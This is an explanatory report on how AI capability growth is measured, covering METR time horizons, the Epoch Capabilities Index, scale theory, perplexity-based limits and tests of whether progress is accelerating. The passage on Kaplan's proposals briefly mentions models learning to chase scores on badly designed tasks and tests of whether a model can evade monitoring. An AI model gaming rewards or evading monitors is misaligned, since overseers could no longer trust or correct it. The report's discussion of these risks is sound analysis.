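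OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often AI agents succeed at tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula gives a rough 50 per cent time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October, if typical tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

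By this calculation, the horizon for real work at OpenAI doubled about every five months, which is fast but somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The horizon itself is much shorter, at about 2.2 hours. Two dates and two groups of tasks are too few to show whether the growth is exponential. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

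Naam finds an even larger gap at 80 per cent reliability. He puts the horizon for real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as high. Some of this gap comes from differences in how fast people work. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, but even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap.

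### Other fields

Performance varies widely even within software work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across fields, using existing benchmarks and approximate human times.

| Field | 50 per cent horizon in mid-2025 | Growth |
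|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

If time horizons double every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap represents about two years of progress. Computer use could therefore be improving as fast as programming but be about two years behind. Self-driving improved much more slowly, so even the fields that METR examined did not share a single growth rate. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

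The science questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. They test knowledge and reasoning but not laboratory work. METR's comparison did not include drug design or scientific simulation.

A time horizon would also be hard to define for specialised systems. AlphaFold always does the same kind of task, so there is no range of short and long tasks from which to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Nobody produces a modern weather forecast by hand, so there is no human completion time to compare with. Forecasters do measure progress in days, but they count how many days ahead a forecast is useful, not how long a person would take to produce it.

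Drug research would suit the method better, because its projects range from an afternoon's data analysis to years of laboratory work. Insilico's average of 13 months to find a drug candidate measures how long people and AI take together, so it is not a time horizon. To calculate one, researchers would have to time scientists on projects of different lengths, give the same projects to AI systems working alone, and wait for experiments to show which results were correct.

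## Combined capability indexes and the problem of scale

Apart from METR's time horizons, most tests of general-purpose models are benchmarks with percentage scores. Epoch AI finds that these tend to saturate within one to three years. To track progress for longer, researchers combine many benchmarks into one index, but the shape of the resulting curve depends partly on how they build the scale.

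### Benchmarks that fill up

When ARC Prize launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its game-like environments, while leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent. The top AI score had doubled more than six times in eight months, or about once every five weeks.

ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored its 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70 per cent with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent with the standard setup and 97.7 per cent with Anthropic's own, according to Zvi. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the setups used.

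Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, have approached the maximum more slowly. The best score was 8 per cent in early 2025. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists company-reported scores of 25 to 41 per cent for that December. The Decoder reports 53.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5.2 could use tools, which may account for part of the last rise. Overall, the score grew ninefold in about 22 months, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach the maximum of 100 per cent in early 2027.

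Scores on MMLU, an older test, have already risen from low to near the maximum. Understanding AI reports 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93. MMLU scores alone would suggest that progress nearly stopped after GPT-4.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

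The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent.
- α is the benchmark's slope. If all the questions are about equally hard, α is high and scores shoot up over a narrow range of capability.
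- σ is the link function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. Ho and colleagues use the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

GPT-4 has an estimated capability (C) of 1.60, and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty (D) of 2.0 and a slope (α) of 2, α(C − D) is 2 × (−0.40) = −0.8 for GPT-4, which gives a score of 31 per cent. For GPT-5 it is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3, which gives 79 per cent. With a slope of 4, the models would score 17 and 93 per cent. The gap in scores grows from 48 to 76 percentage points, although the gap in capability stays at 1.05.

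Researchers know only the scores, so a program estimates the rest by adjusting every capability, difficulty and slope until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks those two took.

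Giving each model a single number is a simplification, but it works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, as Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains. There are exceptions, such as several Claude models that did better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's number is therefore 15 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on Epoch's scale and 46 per cent higher on the original one (2.65 against 1.81), so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

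### The index from 2021 to late 2026

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, with 90 per cent intervals of 6 to 11 and 13 to 18. Epoch AI later separated the models by type, using data to September 2026, and found that record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

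Claude Fable 5 held the record in that analysis, with 162.5 points in June 2026. In November, Zvi put Claude Fable 5.2 at 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 169.8. Epoch's trend line was at about 168 for that month, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was above the trend line but within the range.

Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models. According to hugobowne's notes page *Epoch AI*, it draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The internal and public data overlap too little for AECI and ECI scores to be directly comparable. However, for four OpenAI models whose AECI Anthropic has published, the two scores differ by no more than about 2 points. Outsiders can't check the internal benchmarks, which matter most for Anthropic's newest models.

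### The same progress on two axes

ECI charts show progress as straight lines, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research group Forethought, argued that both show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

The formulas support the comparison. METR's curve for the chance of success on a task is equivalent to

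p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where h is the model's time horizon, t is the task's length and β is the slope. This is the ECI formula with ln h in place of capability and ln t in place of difficulty, so steady gains in capability correspond to exponential growth in h.

The data largely support this too. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon explains 85 per cent of the variation. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's January 2026 estimate of 131 days.

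The table applies the 5-point rule to some of the record-setting models. The last column is a conversion from ECI, not a measurement.

| Model | Released | ECI | Implied time horizon (GPT-5 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 0.04 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 173.4 | 26 |

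The step from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 is about as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 when measured in ECI points, but about 26 times as large when measured in implied hours.

Lewis thinks that treating a model's time horizon as proportional to its capability leads to absurd results. By the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so that single upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier AI progress. He suggests that the exponential growth comes from how people work, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An adult can recall an answer from the times tables in a second but might need weeks of study to solve a problem from a doctoral exam. If he is right, steady gains in an AI's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

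The growth in time horizons is still a real finding. METR's formula doesn't force the horizon to rise, and models could have got stuck at one-hour tasks, but they have kept completing longer ones at a fairly regular pace. Lewis's argument is about the further inference from "the horizon doubles every few months" to "AI becomes twice as capable every few months".

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

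Whether that step is legitimate depends on the type of scale.

- An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. The gap between first and second may be larger or smaller than the gap between second and third.
- On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.
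- A ratio scale also has a true zero, as length and time do, so 20 minutes is twice as long as 10.

Calling one AI model "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale, while saying that progress is linear or "now twice as fast" requires at least an interval scale. Epoch AI considers the ECI linear in this sense, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

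Lewis objects that the equal intervals come from the link function, which the researchers chose. With the logistic curve, going from 50 to 73 per cent on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 88 to 95. With another S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, score = 1 − e^(−e^x), the second step takes a gain only about 56 per cent as large as the first. Lewis says other link functions can fit benchmark data just as well, though he accepts that the choice would change only details of the ECI chart, not its overall shape.

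Lewis worries more about how benchmark makers adapt to the models. They usually design tests that can separate current models and those expected soon. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks separated models more finely, scores could keep rising steadily. Fitting capabilities, difficulties and slopes together can correct for this, but only if every benchmark follows the same basic curve, which he doubts.

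Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could come from this change in benchmarks. METR's time horizons may have a similar problem, because METR combines a set of very short tasks with longer ones that seem to separate models more sharply. If so, the two measures share a distortion and don't independently confirm each other. WeirdML, a benchmark with a lower slope, showed no speed-up, which fits this explanation. But one benchmark is little evidence, and Lewis calls his case far from conclusive.

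Even a perfect interval scale would measure only how well models answer benchmark questions. Relating those scores to capability at work or in research is a separate problem.

### What survives a change of scale

Another scale could rank every model in the same order as the ECI but put larger gaps between some scores and smaller gaps between others. Some claims about progress would still be true on that scale, while others would depend on the sizes of the gaps.

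| Claim | What it needs | Survives? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 is more capable than GPT-5 | Order | Yes |
| DeepSeek took almost 12 months to pass GPT-5 | Order and dates | Yes |
| Reaching a fixed capability takes less training compute each year | Order and amounts of compute | Yes |
| Capability grows linearly, or exponentially | Equal intervals or a true zero | No |
| Progress doubled in speed in 2024 | Equal intervals | No |
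| One model is twice as capable as another | A true zero | No |

The Chinese company DeepSeek first scored higher than GPT-5 on the ECI with a model released on 31 July 2026. Stretching the ECI's scale would not change that delay, because the delay is measured in time. The claim about training compute would also hold, because it compares models at the same level of capability. But Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold yearly saving would change, because they calculated it from straight lines on their own scale.

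One kind of acceleration can also be shown on any scale. If one group of models takes two years to get from one level to another, and a later group takes one year to get between the same two levels, the later group improved faster. But the best models pass each level only once, so this comparison can't be made for them.

A sharp bend is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the scale than a gentle curve, because a smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve but cannot put a sharp bend in it. For the April 2024 break to be an artifact, the scale would have to change fairly abruptly at about the level models had then reached. The switch to new kinds of benchmark could have caused such a change.

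The models' order is not completely reliable either, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, but the ECI ranking seems fairly stable. When Epoch AI refitted the index with older models included, the largest change in rank was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd.

### Units that matter by themselves

The main reply to Lewis is that people don't need a scale of capability to claim exponential growth, because they can measure hours of work, cost, forecast error, warning time or the number of approved drugs. Each of these has a true zero, so four hours of work is twice as much as two, whatever capability turns out to be.

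The measured rate of progress depends on the unit. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, time horizons grow about tenfold a year. The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Errors in official forecasts of Atlantic storm positions have halved roughly once a decade, mostly before AI models arrived. AI weather models then added up to about a day of useful warning. No drug discovered by AI has been approved yet. These measures can't sensibly be averaged into one rate for AI.

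Even within a single field, progress can look exponential or linear depending on the unit. In weather forecasting, exponentially shrinking the errors in a forecast's starting conditions extends its useful range only linearly. An official who needs 48 hours to evacuate a coast cares about warning time, while someone deciding two days ahead which towns to evacuate cares about the error in kilometres.

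A measure with a clear unit can also be a poor guide to what people want to know. Lewis points out that the leading time horizon grew from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies found that software developers worked anywhere from about 20 per cent slower to 20 per cent faster with AI. He considers economic measures the least bad option, because what people pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them. But these measures also reflect subsidised prices, competition and how quickly companies change their habits.

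### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by perplexity, a way of expressing their pretraining loss. Models process text in small pieces called tokens. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69. Log-perplexity therefore has a true zero, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions.

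Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based partly on this number, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In a passage that Zvi quotes, he writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. By his account, equal steps in perplexity need not bring equal gains in ability.

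Comparing companies' results is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare its results directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and test text. It reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other companies would have to agree on a test text and convert their results to a common unit, such as bits per byte.

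Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls this measure an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
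| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. Recent AI progress also follows a third curve when measured by perplexity. Zvi notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the ECI rose by 27 points.

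Kaplan adds that developers could game the number. A limit on pretraining might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures:

- capability indexes such as the ECI, calculated after all training
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors working inside the companies
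- a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress perplexity misses, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, the ECI rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same were true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, progress could slow by at most about half if perplexity stopped improving. Progress here is measured in ECI points a year, so the estimate holds only if the ECI is an interval scale.

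## Statistical tests for steady, slowing and accelerating growth

After choosing a measure and a scale, researchers still have to work out which curve the data follow. Several curves usually fit past data well, so a better test is whether a curve predicts results it wasn't fitted to. A prominent claim in early 2026 that AI progress was levelling off has failed this test. So has the original estimate that time horizons double every seven months, which turned out to be too slow.

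### Why early curves look alike

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. It may be growing exponentially or following a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 or 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 64 | 63.6 | 60.2 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
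| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After six years the three values lie within about 6 per cent of one another, so an error of that size in the last measurement could make a ceiling of 1,000 look like one of 10,000 or like no ceiling. This is one reason METR does not fit logistic curves to its time horizons. When only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

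The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling, in year 10, and even then the exponential is only about twice as high. METR's 95 per cent interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 to 8 hours around an estimate of 3.6, so one such measurement could not show that growth had reached its inflection point.

Epidemiologists had the same problem in the spring of 2020. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's official Covid-19 figures from 1 to 29 March, by which time the lockdown had started to slow the growth in cases. The model matched those figures well, but its 95 per cent range for active cases ran from flattening to continued exponential growth. It gave a 26 per cent chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force. They peaked around 18 April, possibly because Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30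 March.

Even when Castro and colleagues generated artificial data from the model itself, with no gaps or errors, the growth phase was still consistent with very different futures, so better data would not have solved the problem. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. They also warn that a bend in the curve can lead either to a peak or to slower exponential growth. If AI time horizons started to double every seven months instead of every four, growth would have slowed, but this would not show that a ceiling was near.

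### How forecast errors grow

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how far past trends can be extended. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels and computer memory, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Then they made hindcasts, which are forecasts of costs that are already known, using only data from before the forecast date.

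Their model assumes that a technology's cost changes by a constant percentage each year, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so next year's forecast starts from wherever the last shock left the cost. If someone estimates the trend from m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead, the expected squared error is

K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly shock on a logarithmic scale. The τ in the brackets comes from future shocks, which nobody can predict however long the record is. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the growth rate, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

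METR's original record of time horizons covered about six years, from 2019 to early 2025. To apply the formula to it, one also needs a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster progress have larger shocks. Their two fitted relationships, extended to METR's long-run growth rate, give a K of about 0.6 or 1.0. This is a stretch, because even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, improved more slowly than METR's time horizons grew. With the lower value, the typical errors are:

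| Years ahead | Six-year record | Thirty-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 2 | 3.5-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 3 | 5.2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 5 | 10-fold | 4.5-fold |

A forecast that gets the horizon wrong by a factor of ten can still be useful for estimating dates. At METR's long-run rate, the horizon grows 3.6-fold a year, so a tenfold error means a given horizon arrives about 1.8 years earlier or later than predicted.

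A technology's rate of improvement sometimes changes. Farmer and Lafond included such changes in their hindcasts and concluded that they are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. This is reasonable evidence that exponential trends tend to continue, but the selection of technologies weakens it. They chose technologies partly by whether costs had fallen over the whole record, which leaves out some whose progress stopped. They also studied costs rather than capabilities.

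### The claim that growth had passed its inflection point

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School challenged METR's exponential reading. They used METR's own results for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. To these they fitted a logistic curve,

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months in the past.

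They also proposed an explanation. Language models first improved because developers made them larger and trained them on more data. As those gains slowed, developers began training models to reason, which started a new wave of improvement. In their second model the two abilities multiply:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution from reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Each follows its own logistic curve. The fitted inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

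Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and measured horizons.

| Curve | What it was fitted to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizons | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Success on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | Success on individual tasks | 512 |
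| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 |

Judging by their size, the errors are in minutes, so the single logistic curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18.

Measuring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. GPT-5's horizon on these tasks was 137 minutes, and GPT-4's was about 4. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 10 per cent adds about 188 to the sum of squared errors, while predicting twice GPT-4's horizon adds only 16. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 error would count about 40 times as much as the GPT-5 error. The logistic fit therefore depends mostly on a few models from 2025, whose horizons happened to rise in a fairly straight line, like the middle of an S-curve.

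The scores in the table also reflect the fitting methods as much as the curves. METR chose its exponential to minimise errors on a logarithmic scale, so it was bound to do worse when scored in minutes. The clearest sign of this is in the last row, where the double exponential scored eight times worse than METR's curve. With γ₂ close to zero, the double exponential turns into a plain exponential like METR's, so it could not have scored worse if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the horizons directly.

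Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the comparison is not fair, that their models have more adjustable parameters than METR's, and that they tested each curve on the data used to fit it. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show that a plateau fits about as well. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract still presents the work as a warning about fragile forecasts rather than a forecast.

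### The fitted ceiling and the horizons of 2026

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so the fit gives a testable prediction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the models released on either side of the inflection date, 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3 reached 1 hour 32 minutes in April, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives about 1 hour 43 minutes for 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 3 hours 25 minutes.

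Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed it. METR published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for the model on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. That measurement alone was not decisive because its margin of error was wide.

Later measurements use METR's enlarged set of tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about 5.3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, though its interval starts at 5 hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours, so all of it lies above the ceiling. The update by Kinniment and colleagues puts the best models at about 40 hours by November. Even METR's largest correction for errors in its human completion times, a 60 per cent cut, would leave about 16 hours, three times the ceiling.

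These results rule out the fitted curve, but not logistic growth in general. A new logistic curve fitted to the longer record will have a higher ceiling. That ceiling would be no better supported than the old one until growth had visibly slowed, as the example with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 shows.

The original exponential also failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 1 hour in February 2025, so doubling every seven months would have produced 8 hours by late November 2026, a fifth of the measured figure. The model with separate base and reasoning curves missed by even more because it falls below the seven-month doubling line after July 2026.

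A fivefold miss could happen even if growth had not sped up. With a six-year record and a K of 0.6, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about 3.2-fold after 21 months, and roughly a one-in-seven chance of a miss of fivefold or more in either direction. But the miss is probably more surprising than the formula implies, because METR's record has been smoother than a K of 0.6 suggests. A straight line explains 98 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

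### New breakthroughs and chains of S-curves

Ge and colleagues' best argument, which does not depend on their fit, is that anyone who extends METR's line is in effect predicting that new breakthroughs will arrive in time to replace the ones that run out. Breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but another is not guaranteed.

They support this with a theorem about the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. With four curves, all four grow at first, and the product grows at four times the rate of a single curve. As the curves level off one by one, the rate falls to three times, then two, then one, and finally the product stops growing. On a logarithmic chart, the line gradually gets less steep. It stays straight only if a new curve starts growing whenever an old one levels off, and a particularly strong new curve can make the line steeper.

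The usual reply is that long exponential trends have often come from a series of techniques, each replacing the last as it approached its limits. Chipmakers repeatedly changed manufacturing techniques in this way, and in Farmer and Lafond's data the cost of a transistor still fell by an average of about 39 per cent a year over 38 years. Someone who fitted an S-curve to any single technique would have predicted the end of the trend too early.

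The next technique can also arrive late, as it did in protein structure prediction, where the best scores in the CASP contests hardly moved for 14 years before deep learning raised them. Neither example establishes which pattern general-purpose AI will follow. The horizons measured so far show only that any levelling off in the gains from reasoning training had not yet slowed growth by late 2026. They can't show whether reasoning training still had room to improve or a newer technique had taken over.

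### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for the opposite change, a shortening of the doubling time. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50 per cent time horizon
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

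Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, t is time in years and the other letters are numbers fitted to the data.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt |
| Two lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and to the rest |
| Line with a possible break | a + bt, with at most one change of slope |
| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) |
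| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) |

Epoch AI first took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line in this test means that the time horizon grows exponentially. The exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The method avoids the main weakness of the paper by Ge and colleagues. For time horizons, Epoch AI first fitted each curve only to models released up to January 2024 and measured how well the curve predicted later ones. It then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves after each. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months. A close fit to past data therefore does not improve a curve's ranking unless the curve also predicts well.

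Epoch AI repeated the analysis with four versions of the data. One version used only models that set a record when they appeared, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two filled in a value for every day so that a period with many releases wouldn't count for more than a quiet one. Epoch AI also removed single models, or blocks of days, to see whether the ranking changed. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

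Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The pair of lines predicted best across the measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their recent training on such conditions, which may explain the result. The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone undetected.

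This is the best statistical evidence that general-purpose AI sped up in 2024. METR's estimates also show a speedup, even on the old task set, where horizons have doubled every 109 days since 2024, much faster than the long-run rate. But the three measures in Epoch AI's test are not independent. For example, FrontierMath contributes to both the ECI and the mathematics index.

Epoch AI also knew about reasoning models when it chose the eight curves. A forecaster in January 2024 would not have thought of fitting these models separately, so the success of the paired lines is little evidence of how well anyone could have predicted the change. A line with a break can become less steep, but none of the eight is an S-curve, so the test did not include the kind of levelling off that Ge and colleagues proposed.

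If the trend is two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, the doubling time fell once and has been roughly constant since, whereas with an exponential or hyperbolic curve it would keep falling. The data up to April were not enough to distinguish these possibilities, which lead to very different forecasts for 2027. METR's November doubling time is no shorter than its January estimate for models since 2024, which is weak evidence for a constant faster pace.

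The finding mainly covers mathematics and programming, two fields in which programs can check the answers and AI companies have worked hard to improve their models. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in work without such checks. None of the four measures covers drug design or weather forecasting.

### Forecasts for 2026 and their outcomes

Forecasts made before the results are known provide another out-of-sample test, but few have been resolved so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses.

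Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Her median forecast for the longest 50 per cent time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a 20 per cent chance to a figure below about 15 hours and the same chance to one above about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours because growth might have sped up.

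The horizon was about 40 hours in November, near the top of her range. She underestimated it by a factor of about 1.7, or three-quarters of a doubling. METR could still report a longer horizon before the year ends.

Cotra lost confidence in the forecast within weeks. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it. So far this revision has been less accurate than the original forecast, since it is at least 2.5 times too high.

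She reasoned partly that long tasks may not be much harder than medium ones. A person debugging a program for an hour cannot easily hand off parts of the work, but a team can divide a project that lasts months into smaller jobs. An AI that reliably handled two-week jobs might then manage projects of almost any length, and its time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. A reply to Todd's article on acceleration objects that people don't work this way. A junior developer who can finish a feature in several weeks may still be unable to plan and direct a project that takes years.

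Cotra did better on the ECI. The record was 154 in January, and she added a year's growth at the recent rate of 15.5 points to get her median forecast of 169. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 in November, which put it about three and a half months of growth above her forecast. Extending the post-2024 trend in a straight line therefore predicted the score fairly well. The year before, she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark she forecast, so she does not consistently underestimate it.

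She listed things AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026, and was about 80 per cent confident in each. One was writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. In September, OpenAI's agents produced a more important result than such a paper would need, the Navier–Stokes proof, although completing a whole paper without human help is a stricter test.

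Several people also predicted the results of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Todd estimated its time horizons from its score on Anthropic's internal index and called the 80 per cent horizon a key test of whether AI was accelerating. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's jump on the same index into an 87-hour time horizon. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports what superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected by the end of the year.

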